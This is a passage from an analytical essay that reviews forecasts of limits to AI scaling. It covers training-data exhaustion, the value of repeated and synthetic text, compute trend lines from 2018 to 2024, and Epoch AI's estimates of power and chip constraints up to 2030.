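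American data centres added about 40 TWh of demand in 2025, or roughly 9 GW of new grid connections if the centres use half of their connected capacity. To meet Berkeley Lab's central forecast, utilities and on-site generators would have to add an average of 17 GW a year until 2030, nearly twice the 2025 rate. They would have to speed up just as TSMC's new factories begin to ease the wafer shortage. If power suppliers can't keep up, 2028 could be the first year when power limits the whole industry.

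## Forecasts of when training data would run out

Suppliers can build more chip factories and power stations, but the stock of human-written text grows slowly, so forecasters have asked when AI developers will use it up. The best-known forecast, from 2022, was that high-quality text would run out before 2026. No developer has reported reaching that point. Yet published training sets have stopped growing, and developers rely more on text written by AI models and on training methods that need little text. Either the forecasters misjudged the stock of text, or developers changed course because text was running short, as forecast.

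### Two curves and the date they cross

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated the data stock, meaning the total amount of usable human-written text, and projected the year when training sets would grow to that size.

They estimated the stock of all text in five ways. One method multiplied the tens of billions of pages on the indexed web by 500 to 50,000 words per page. Another multiplied the number of internet users by the number of words each writes in a year. The combined estimate was about 740 trillion words, with a 90% range from 69 trillion to 71,000 trillion.

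To estimate the stock of high-quality text, the team counted the words in digitised books, scientific papers and public code. These sources made up 30% to 50% of the best training sets of the time, so the team assumed they made up the same share of all high-quality text and scaled the count up to 9 trillion words. This assumption limited the estimate for all other sources, including the web, to little more than two words for each word of books, papers and code, however many good web pages existed.

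The team projected the size of training sets in two ways. The first extended the past trend, in which the largest sets doubled about every 16 months and had reached 2 trillion words by October 2022. The second started from a forecast of computing budgets and assumed that the best size for a training set grows with the square root of the budget.

By the central estimates, the stock of high-quality data was 4.5 times the size of the largest training set. Training sets were growing by 69% a year and the stock by 4% to 5%, so training sets would match the stock in about three years, around late 2025. The team's full model, which also accounted for the uncertainty in these figures, gave a median date of mid-2024.

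| Forecast made | Text counted | Basis for growth of training sets | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality | Past trend | 2024 | 2023–2025 |
| 2022 | High-quality | Computing budgets | 2024 | 2023–2025 |
| 2022 | Lower-quality | Past trend | 2032 | 2028–2039 |
| 2022 | Lower-quality | Computing budgets | 2040 | 2034–2048 |
| 2024 | All usable public text, with repeats | Both | 2028 | 2026–2032 |

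The 2022 ranges are 90% intervals, and the 2024 range is an 80% interval. Villalobos and colleagues said all the 2022 dates depended on current trends continuing, and they listed ways the trends might break. For example, someone might find a reliable automatic way to pick good text out of poor sources, or synthetic data (text that AI models write) might prove useful.

### Why the date moved to 2028

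In 2024 the team raised its estimate of the usable stock to 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a piece of text averaging about 0.8 English words, so the 2022 estimate of 9 trillion words equals about 11 trillion tokens.

Epoch AI attributes the increase to two findings from 2023. Researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections of books and papers. This removed the limit on web text and raised the estimate about fivefold. Others had shown that a model can learn from the same text several times, which multiplied the effective stock by another two to five. Together these changes raise 11 trillion tokens to between 110 and 275 trillion, close to the new estimate.

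The estimated stock of text was almost 30 times larger, but the forecast date moved only four years later because training sets grow exponentially. If they double every year, 30 times more text lasts only five years longer. Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, still saw "a serious bottleneck" ahead.

### From 30 times more text to 900 times more computing

Epoch AI estimated how much computing the remaining text could support in another 2024 study, which examined whether scaling could continue until 2030. The largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens. The indexed web held about 500 trillion, excluding duplicates, or roughly 30 times as many. The 500 trillion is larger than the 300 trillion above because it includes text too poor to train on.

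The conversion to computing uses a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For a given number of FLOP, a developer gets the best model by increasing parameters and tokens in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters, used a similar amount of computing to the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but beat it because it was trained on four times as much text.

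Under this rule, a model trained on 30 times more text should be 30 times larger, so training it takes 30 × 30 = 900 times more computing. A model trained on 500 trillion tokens would have 25 trillion parameters and take 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 8 × 10²⁸. The computing used in the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, a 900-fold increase takes about five years, so text would last until 2029.

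The stock of usable data was very uncertain, but this shifts the forecast date by only about five years. The stock could be as low as 100 trillion tokens if only existing web archives are usable, or as high as 3,000 trillion if private data counts. With training sets doubling every year, the data would run out in about 2027 on the low estimate and about 2032 on the high one.

Developers can also use up text faster by "overtraining", which means training a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends. Many do this because smaller models cost less to run once trained. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 10 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends. At 100 times the recommended ratio, a training run would use 10 times as much text for the same amount of computing, on a model a tenth of the size. That would bring the date forward by a little over three years, so Epoch AI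 projected that heavy overtraining would exhaust the stock by 2025.

If text ran out, extra chips would become less useful only gradually, because a developer could keep the training set at 300 trillion tokens and enlarge only the model. Epoch AI calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing before they levelled off.

Images and video might roughly double the stock. The internet holds perhaps 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, which comes to 440 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second. Epoch AI was unsure how much this data would improve a model's use of language.

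### What a repeated token is worth

The allowance for repeats is based on an experiment by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In the main comparison, models of the same size were trained on the same number of tokens, but some used only new text while others repeated a smaller set several times. The team then measured each model's loss on text it had not been trained on, where a higher loss means worse predictions.

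Four passes were nearly as good as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. The team fitted a formula to the results:

new-text equivalent = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent passes' worth of new text |
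|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| No limit | 16.0 |

Later experiments support the 2023 formula's estimate for a few passes over the same text, but not its estimates for many. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 new ones. But at 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about five passes, compared with about 25 under the 2023 formula. In about a quarter of the runs they could compare, a model that repeated its text did worse than one that stopped after a single pass, which the formula does not allow for. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, also found that repetition eventually does harm, although stronger weight decay, which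 keeps a model's parameters small, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

The 2024 forecast assumed that repeating text could stretch the supply twofold to fivefold, which still looks reasonable. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, four passes over the same billion tokens were worth about as much as one pass over 2.8 to 3.4 billion new tokens. The assumption may be too generous for the largest models, because the best number of passes over a fixed amount of text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A developer who has run out of web text and keeps building larger models is also working with a fixed amount of text. But the experimental models were far smaller than commercial ones, so the trend may not continue.

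### Training sets by late 2026

The largest training sets grew sixfold in about two years, from 2.5 trillion tokens (2 trillion words) in 2022 to about 15 trillion in 2024. This was roughly twice the growth that the 2022 trend implied. The forecasters were therefore wrong about how much good text existed, but they did not overestimate how quickly developers would use it.

The published sizes of training sets have hardly grown since. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained a 2025 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). In August 2026, *Motif 3* (2026) reported that another new model was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, or more than 15 trillion by other developers' way of counting. If the largest training sets had kept doubling every year, they would have held about 75 trillion tokens by late 2026. The leading American laboratories do not publish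 their figures, so their training sets may be much larger.

A developer may use a small training set for reasons other than running out of text. The Korean developers of A.X K2 trained it on 8.5 trillion tokens, fewer than the 10 trillion they used for their previous model, and it was still much better. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that they had a fixed computing budget, chose a smaller but better mixture of text, and expected further gains from more data. Their limit therefore seems to have been computing rather than the supply of text.

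Some prominent people in AI said that text had run out. In January 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" (quoted by the software company SAP from *The Guardian*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the world had reached "peak data", according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*, which disputes the idea. Musk's statement is implausible if taken literally, since the largest known training sets were about 3% of the indexed web, but more plausible if it refers only to the best text.

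Other explanations for the pause do not involve data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the view that companies ran out of chips for larger training runs just as researchers found cheaper ways to improve models. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, insisted that "pre-training isn't dead", referring to the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The chip shortage fits with the packaging and memory shortages of 2023 to 2025. Moonshot AI, at least, still saw room for gains from pre-training in 2026. Its Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, up from 1 trillion in K2, and its developers argued that makers of open models had neglected pre-training, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

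### Synthetic text

Developers can get more from existing text by having a model rewrite it. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K2, rewriting factual passages in chunks and turning mathematics into something like a student's notes. Training on several versions of the same material may teach a model more than repeating one version. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further with a recipe that uses only synthetic data.

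Models can also write new training material, which is most reliable when a computer can check the result. For example, a developer can generate many programs, run tests on each and keep those that pass. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that generating a whole training set of good enough quality would take about as much computing as the training itself. If so, a developer who ran out of text could continue by using roughly twice the computing, and would need more chips and power instead of more human-written text. Nobody had shown at the time that this worked for pre-training a leading model.

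Training on unchecked synthetic text is risky because a model that learns from other models' output also learns their errors. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes research in *npj Artificial Intelligence* which found that this can gradually erode performance, along with a way to contain the damage. The problem gets worse as AI-written pages spread across the web. These pages also make the web larger without adding human writing, so a forecaster who measured only the web's size would overestimate the supply of good text.

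### From documents to tasks

Laboratories have also put more effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Hall (2026) explains in *There is no posttraining data commons* that this requires a different kind of data. Each task needs a starting environment, a goal, tools for the model and a grader that scores the result. People had spent decades putting documents online for other reasons, but hardly anyone had saved tasks in this form.

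Software is the main exception, because programmers keep old versions of their code along with requests for changes and automatic tests, but most of these records are unusable. SWE-bench, a well-known test of AI coding, began with a little over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Of these, 11,407 had both a stated goal and a test, and only 2,294 of those could be made to run. OpenAI then paid 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500. A later audit found that about a sixth of the 500 were faulty. At those rates, about one code change in 160 would become a sound task.

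A model can attempt the same task many times from the same starting point, so laboratories need far fewer tasks than documents, though it is unclear how many fewer. Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes, or isolated computing environments, to train and test Kimi K3, but many of them were probably copies for repeated attempts at the same tasks.

Developers have to make most of the tasks themselves, so a forecaster cannot predict a shortage by estimating when an existing stock will run out. The useful figures are how many sound tasks a laboratory can produce each month and at what cost. Tasks are more like packaging capacity than web text, because laboratories could increase the supply by paying for it.

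### Was it a false alarm?

There is a strong case that the 2022 version of the forecast failed. High-quality text was supposed to run out before 2026, and "almost surely" before 2027. By 2024, developers were training on about 12 trillion words, more than the team's central estimate of all the high-quality text in the world, and much usable text was left. Outsiders could see chips, memory and power holding developers back, but nobody has shown that a large training run stopped for lack of text.

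One defense of the forecast is that it looks wrong only because people acted on it. It assumed that trends would continue, and they did not. Published training sets stopped growing within about two years, and developers turned to alternatives the forecasters had listed, including better filters and synthetic text. Muennighoff and colleagues cite the 2022 forecast on their first page as a reason for studying training on repeated data, and their results then helped to move the forecast date later.

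That defence fails for the 2022 forecast of when high-quality text would run out. Even if the warning deserves all the credit for the work on repetition, better filtering of web text would still have raised the stock to about 55 trillion tokens without that work, more than three times the largest known training set. The warning may also have led researchers to improve their filters, but they had good reason to do so anyway, since cleaner text makes better models however much of it there is. The forecast therefore counts as a false alarm, caused mainly by a stock estimate that was several times too low.

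It is too early to tell whether the 2024 forecast, which gave a range of 2026 to 2032, was right. Epoch AI proposed checking whether laboratories start to spend more on data than on computing, as they should if data becomes the bottleneck. No laboratory has reported anything close to that. But this test could miss a real shortage, because most of the cost of synthetic text or practice tasks is computing. A laboratory that bought chips to make up for missing text would record the expense as computing.

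Details of the largest training runs would be better evidence. A laboratory that was short of text would make several passes over its best material and accept pages that it used to throw away. Filtering for one open web collection removed about 85% of its tokens as too low in quality, so a laboratory that still filters that strictly and makes a single pass is probably not short of text. The most direct test would be to train two large models with the same amount of computing, one on new human text and the other on repeated or synthetic text. The difference in quality would indicate how much more new text would help, and equal quality would mean that the supply of text was not the limit.

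Laboratories may have moved to reinforcement learning because their internal tests showed that extra text had stopped helping, in which case the forecasters had identified a real limit. It seems somewhat more likely that they moved because reinforcement learning brought larger gains for the same money, and would have done so even with unlimited text, since chip shortages and cheaper methods explain the public record at least as well as a shortage of text does. Comparing the timing of the move with the internal test results would help to show why they changed methods.

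Restrictions on access could still make training data run out sooner than forecast. The estimates count text that exists, but Lorica (2026) reports in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that owners are attaching more conditions to its use. In 2024 Epoch AI thought copyright was unlikely to reduce the total much, though it might deprive developers of some of the best sources, such as books and major newspapers.

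## Forecasts from trend lines and budgets, 2018 to 2024

The forecasts covered so far start from a physical input such as packaging, electricity or text. Between 2018 and 2024, other forecasters started from the total computing used for the largest AI models. They measured how fast it was growing, extended the trend, and asked when it would become too expensive. Some came close to predicting the actual growth after 2020. Hardly any named a physical input that would run short, because their models were mostly about money.

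### The 3.4-month doubling

The first well-known trend line comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post usually called "AI and Compute". The researchers estimated how much computing went into training a series of prominent systems. Where they could, they counted the operations in the model. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and the estimated share of that speed the chips had reached. Training AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, took 300,000 times as much computing as training AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. At that rate, the computing used doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year, whereas before 2012 it had doubled about every two years.

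Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. Researchers typically trained on one to eight GPUs until 2014 and on 10 to 100 over the next two years. OpenAI therefore expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips and physics to limit how good each chip could get. It thought the absolute limits were far away, since the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But at tenfold growth a year, the hardware for the largest run would go from $5 million to $1 trillion, a factor of 200,000, in a little over five years.

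Two months later, Carey (2018) did this calculation more carefully in *Interpreting AI compute trends*. AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million, including experiments. Computing was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so continuing the trend would raise the cost of the largest run tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company willing to spend $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research in a year, could sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of American GDP could sustain it for five or six years. Even if new hardware made computing 1,000 times cheaper, the trend would last ten years at most. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a congressional committee that he expected it to continue for another five.

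Carey's figures were upper bounds, and the trend ended long before it reached them. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the largest training run grew by less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten. Forecasters of this period measured training in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaFLOPS-days, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took 3,640 in 2020, just under twice as much.

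This pause most likely happened because developers saw no reason yet to spend ten times more every year. No shortage of money or physical inputs explains it. GPT-3 probably cost under $5 million to train, a tiny fraction of what large technology companies could afford, and used a small share of the world's chips. A forecaster who looked only for the point where money or chips ran out would have missed the pause.

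### Lohn and Musser's three limits

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser published *AI and Compute* with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They predicted that the 3.4-month doubling in training compute would end within two to three years, if it had not ended already. They cited the cost of training, the supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of passing data between thousands of chips.

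They began with the public rental price of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which was about $450 per petaFLOPS-day. On their trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 should have taken just over a million petaFLOPS-days to train and cost more than $450 million. They then compared the rising cost with the costs of some famous projects.

| Cost of one training run | Amount | Date on the trend line |
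|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole American economy for a year | About $25 trillion | June 2026 |

The last date is easy to check. Going from $460 million to $25 trillion means multiplying by about 54,000, which takes just under 16 doublings. At 3.4 months each, they take four and a half years, from the end of 2021 to the middle of 2026. Cheaper chips would not delay the date much. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and with a doubling every two years it would move to May 2027.

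Lohn and Musser greatly overestimated the supply of AI chips because they assumed that data centres' share of Nvidia's revenue was also their share of its chips. They started from 123 million GPUs of all kinds shipped in one quarter of 2021. Nvidia's 15% share came to about 75 million a year. Data centres brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser allotted them 37% of its chips, or 28 million. Nvidia reportedly had 80% of the data-centre market, which gave a total of 35 million AI chips a year. But a data-centre chip costs far more than a gaming chip, so Nvidia earns the same revenue from far fewer of them. It reportedly shipped 2.64 million data-centre GPUs in 2022, less than a tenth of Lohn and Musser's figure for the company. Even in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a rate of 3.2 million a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

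Lohn and Musser knew that the figure of 35 million chips a year was probably much too high, but argued that it did not need to be precise. Given their trend line, they were right. Three years of production at that rate is 105 million chips. If each performs 163 trillion operations a second for three years, the total is about 19 billion petaFLOPS-days. The trend line rises from one million petaFLOPS-days to that total in about 14 doublings, or four years, so a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre by December 2025. With a tenth as many chips, that date would be only about 11 months earlier.

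With growth this steep, almost any error in estimated supply seems to make little difference to the forecast date, but computing has actually grown much more slowly. At 3.6-fold a year, roughly the rate since 2020, a tenfold error in the number of chips moves the date by 1.8 years. A packaging line can be built in that time, so a forecaster using the slower trend would have needed a much more accurate chip count.

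For the third limit, Lohn and Musser described how developers were splitting large models across chips. Each copy of the 530-billion-parameter model Megatron-Turing was spread over 280 GPUs in 35 servers, with every layer divided among eight GPUs. The GPUs have to keep exchanging results, which takes more time as the model grows. Lohn and Musser called managing this traffic "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could split models like GPT-3 much further.

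### What came true

| Prediction in January 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The 3.4-month doubling would end by about 2024 | Right, but it had ended around 2018 |
| AI chips would be scarce | Right from 2023, because of packaging |
| Computing might get more expensive | Right for rental prices in 2026 |
| Communication between chips was the main obstacle | Probably wrong |
| Progress would depend less on adding computing | Mostly wrong |

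The first prediction was correct but came too late to be very useful. Lohn and Musser thought the trend had continued almost unbroken until GPT-3, because their trend line ran well below the record-setting systems. The line gives 20,000 petaFLOPS-days for the largest model when GPT-3 came out in 2020. Extended back to October 2017, it gives only about 35, although AlphaGo Zero had already used 1,860 by then. GPT-3 therefore looked only slightly behind the trend, even though growth from one record to the next had nearly stopped.

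On the trend line, the largest training run of March 2023 should have cost nearly $10 billion. OpenAI released GPT-4 that month, but its chief executive put the cost at $100 million, according to *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

The chip-supply prediction deserves more credit, although they described the shortage of early 2022, when chips were short for cars, phones and game consoles, and GPUs sold for two or three times their list price. The AI shortage of 2023 came from a lack of packaging capacity, which they did not mention. Someone who read their warning would have known to reserve chips early, but not which factories to expand. They were also right that prices could rise. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026) puts the spot price of computing more than 40% above its low in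 February.

Communication between chips did not stop developers from building larger clusters. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Companies would have had little reason to put so many chips on one site if the chips could not work together, though a large data centre does not prove that anyone trains one model on all of it.

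Lohn and Musser were most wrong about what developers would do once growth slowed. They expected developers to rely more on better algorithms and on smaller models built for particular uses, and advised the American government to invest in researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing. Their example was AlphaFold, a protein-folding system that had needed only a few weeks on 16 TPUs. The leading companies improved their algorithms quickly but also spent more on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. That is enormous by earlier standards, but only about a five-hundredth of what the trend line implied for a single model that year.

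### Cotra and Davidson's budgets

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a longer-range model in 2020 to estimate when AI might transform the economy. She used comparisons with the human brain, the "biological anchors", to estimate how much computing it would take to train such an AI. To estimate when someone could afford that much computing, she combined three forecasts, which *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists as hardware prices, willingness to spend, and the efficiency of algorithms. The model has no separate forecasts for physical inputs such as packaging, memory and power, which can affect its result only by changing the price of computing.

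Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) extended this model by adding the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. Both models measure effective computing, which is physical computing multiplied by software efficiency. In an example published by Open Philanthropy, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software.

John Crox compared these forecasts with Epoch AI's data in 2025, and Scott Alexander summarises the result in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra and Davidson's forecasts were close for spending and the price of computing, but far too low for algorithmic progress. By Epoch AI's figures, the physical computing used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, so effective computing, the product of the two, grew nearly 11-fold a year.

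Forecasts of spending on training runs implied growth in computing close to what was measured. Davidson expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $4 billion, in line with Cotra's projection. Cotra had spending double every 2.5 years, so $4 billion in 2030 implies about $1 billion in 2025. Lohn and Musser thought GPT-3 had probably cost about $4.6 million in 2020, so spending would have to grow 2.9-fold a year to reach $1 billion in 2025. Cotra also expected a dollar to buy about 1.3 times as much computing each year, so physical computing would grow 3.9-fold a year, close to the measured 3.6-fold. The match is partly luck, because some of the measured growth came from longer training runs, which neither forecaster allowed for.

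Cotra underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. She expected their efficiency to double every two to three years, or about quadruple in five. At the measured rate, it grew about 240-fold over five years. Cotra had relied mainly on one study, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that because researchers can optimise directly for a simple benchmark. Later research suggested the opposite, that progress is fastest on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any other.

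Alexander gives 3.6-fold as the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, but he may have repeated the measured figure for physical computing by mistake. Davidson's report puts Cotra's growth in effective computing at about 2.3-fold a year. Whichever figure is right, the forecast of algorithmic progress was much too low.

### Davidson's estimate of chip production

Davidson did look at one part of the supply chain, chip production. He expected a "wake-up", when governments and large companies would see how much money AI could make. After that, he thought, the speed of chip production would limit the world's computing, rather than willingness to pay. This is close to what happened after 2022.

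To estimate how fast chip production could grow, he looked at TSMC's past revenue growth, the growth of munitions output in the Second World War, and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory. He averaged the middle of the range he took from each and got growth of about 22%, or 25% a year when compounded. Growth of more than about 49% a year would have surprised him. He called the numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", but they were fairly good. TSMC's revenue grew by 36% in 2025, and the company forecasts 44% growth in 2026, though some of that growth comes from higher prices.

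In Davidson's model, the largest training run can at first grow much faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's chips. He thought this share could rise between tenfold and a thousandfold. Once it can rise no further, growth in spending on the largest run slows from 97% to 22%, the rate at which the factories grow. In practice, AI companies were similarly able to take wafers from phone makers until 2026.

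The model fails for packaging and high-bandwidth memory, where AI companies had little room to expand. Davidson considered factories, staff and revenue when he estimated chip production, but not packaging, memory or electricity. He therefore identified the probable limit of 2026 three years ahead, which is enough time to build a factory, but missed the two earlier limits. He also gave no calendar date for the wake-up, so a chipmaker could not have used his forecast to decide when to start building.

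### Why a correct total can hide a shortage

A model built from spending and price can predict total computing well without identifying which input is short. If buyers have $60 billion to spend and a working AI chip costs $30,000, the model forecasts 2 million chips. If there is only enough packaging capacity for 1.5 million, buyers bid the price up to $40,000, and the forecaster finds that computing cost a third more than expected. A memory shortage of the same size would raise the price by the same amount. If suppliers instead held the price at $30,000 and rationed chips, spending would come to $45 billion, and the forecaster might conclude that demand had been weak.

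Davidson knew that demand could raise prices, but left this out to keep the model simple. He treated spending as the number of chips and price as the computing power of each one. The simplification was reasonable for a forecast covering decades, in which a doubling of prices matters little next to a thousandfold increase in computing. But someone deciding which factory to build in 2024 needed to know how demand would affect prices.

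Total computing kept growing fast through the shortages of 2023 to 2026, so growth measured over those years already includes their effect. Extending the trend line therefore assumes that suppliers will keep clearing shortages at about the same speed. That assumption has been reasonable so far, which is probably why simple extrapolation predicted total computing well, but the method cannot predict a shortage that takes longer to clear.

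The budget ceilings in these models were also too high to matter. Cotra let spending on one training run grow quickly until it reached 1% of American GDP, or more than $200 billion. Lohn and Musser used all of GDP as their last marker. Shortages began when the largest runs cost around $100 million, because a chip factory's capacity is fixed for a year or more, however much its customers can spend.

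### The chip industry's roadmap

An online essay from late 2021 used the chip industry's official roadmap to argue that chips were still improving, though many people in the industry, including Nvidia's chief executive, were saying that progress had nearly stopped. The number of transistors that fit on a given area had doubled every 2.5 years for half a century, and the roadmap showed this continuing until about 2028.

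The author concluded that memory was more likely than transistors to hold computing back in the short term. DRAM stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor, and a capacitor that is too small cannot hold enough charge to read reliably, so prices and capacities had stagnated since about 2010. The author saw no physical barrier to linking many more chips together. Soon afterward, Lohn and Musser called communication the main obstacle.

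The author reviewed the essay four years later and found that its forecasts had a mixed record. TSMC's 3 nm process had raised the highest density by only about 35%, and memory built into the processor had almost stopped shrinking, which the author thought should have been foreseeable. The roadmap's target for 2028 had slipped to 2033, partly because better packaging had made smaller transistors less urgent. DRAM density was still doubling about once a decade, slow but faster than the author had expected. Little had been heard of most of the new kinds of memory that had looked promising in 2021.

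The essay identified memory as a bottleneck more than three years before high-bandwidth memory became the main limit in 2025, early enough for a memory maker to build a factory. But it gave no date or size for a shortage, and it explained only part of the cause. Memory ran short mainly because AI demand outgrew what factories could produce. Slow progress in density made this worse, since a doubling every decade adds only about 7% a year to the memory that a wafer yields. Nearly all extra supply has to come from more wafers, and therefore from new factories. The essay described packaging as a promising technology but did not suggest that it might run short.

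### A thousand times GPT-4

Forecasters had much better data by March 2024, when CNAS projected that the largest training runs would use about 1,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. It estimated that the computing used was doubling every seven months and the cost about every ten months.

At those rates, a 1,000-fold increase takes ten doublings, or just under six years, so one that began with GPT-4's release would be complete at the start of 2029. The cost would rise about 130-fold. If GPT-4's final run cost $50 million, the larger one would cost about $6.5 billion, which a large technology company can afford. CNAS allowed extra time in case growth slowed as budgets rose.

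The CNAS projection is on course so far. Epoch AI puts growth in training computing at 3.6-fold a year, which is a doubling about every six and a half months. This is weaker confirmation than independent data would be, because CNAS took its trends from Epoch AI. But the trend did continue after CNAS used it, through two years in which packaging and then memory were in short supply.

CNAS expected cost and "possibly hardware limitations" to slow growth in the long run, and noted that Nvidia was already shipping hundreds of thousands of new chips. The summary roughly projects how large training runs might become by 2029, but omits the packaging shortage that was already limiting the supply of those chips. It also has no estimate of the electricity that a run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need.

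## Models that checked each input in turn

CNAS projected how large training runs might become but did not check whether suppliers could deliver the chips and electricity. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Epoch AI examined four possible limits: power, chips, data, and the delays in passing results between chips. Its researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. They thought power would probably be the first input to limit anything larger. It is too early to judge the 2030 forecast, but they also made claims about chip supply from 2024 to 2026 that can now be checked.

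### Four supplies in one unit

Gigawatts, wafers and pages of text have no common unit, so the researchers converted each supply into the largest training run it would allow. For chips, the conversion is:

training run in FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so 16 million of them running at 40% of that speed for six months would complete 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For power, the researchers used a forecast of how many operations future chips would perform per watt, and for data, DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

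Most of the numbers in these formulas were uncertain, so the researchers gave each one a low, middle and high value, simulated many random combinations, and reported the range that held the middle 80% of the results. They assumed that a training run could last two to nine months and that one company could devote 16% to 40% of the world's AI chips to it. They based those percentages on Google, which probably owned about a third of all AI computing capacity at the start of 2024 and might use 80% of its share for training.

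| Possible limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2–45 GW for one company, over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | Does not apply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI ranked power as the tightest limit and chips second, but the ranges overlap so much that the order is far from certain. If the estimates for power and chips were independent, and each followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, power would be the tighter limit about three times in four. Data could also run out first, since its range starts lower than the range for chips.

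### How much power a run would need

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts with its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 MW. If training runs kept growing about fourfold a year, the largest in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute. With nothing else changed, it would need 135 GW, more than a quarter of the average output of all American power plants in 2023.

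Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce this:

- Chips would do about four times as much work per watt by 2030, since their efficiency had been improving 1.28-fold a year.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which would double the work per watt.
- Runs would last three times as long, or about seven months instead of Llama's 72 days.

Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24 (4 × 2 × 3), from 135 GW to about 6 GW. The third only spreads the same energy over more time, so the estimate depends on developers being willing to wait.

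To estimate supply, the researchers began with the total capacity of American data centres, roughly 40 GW. At 15% growth a year, this would reach about 90 GW by 2030. Other uses, such as ordinary cloud services, would take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company could put about 26% of the 30 GW, or 8 GW, into one training run.

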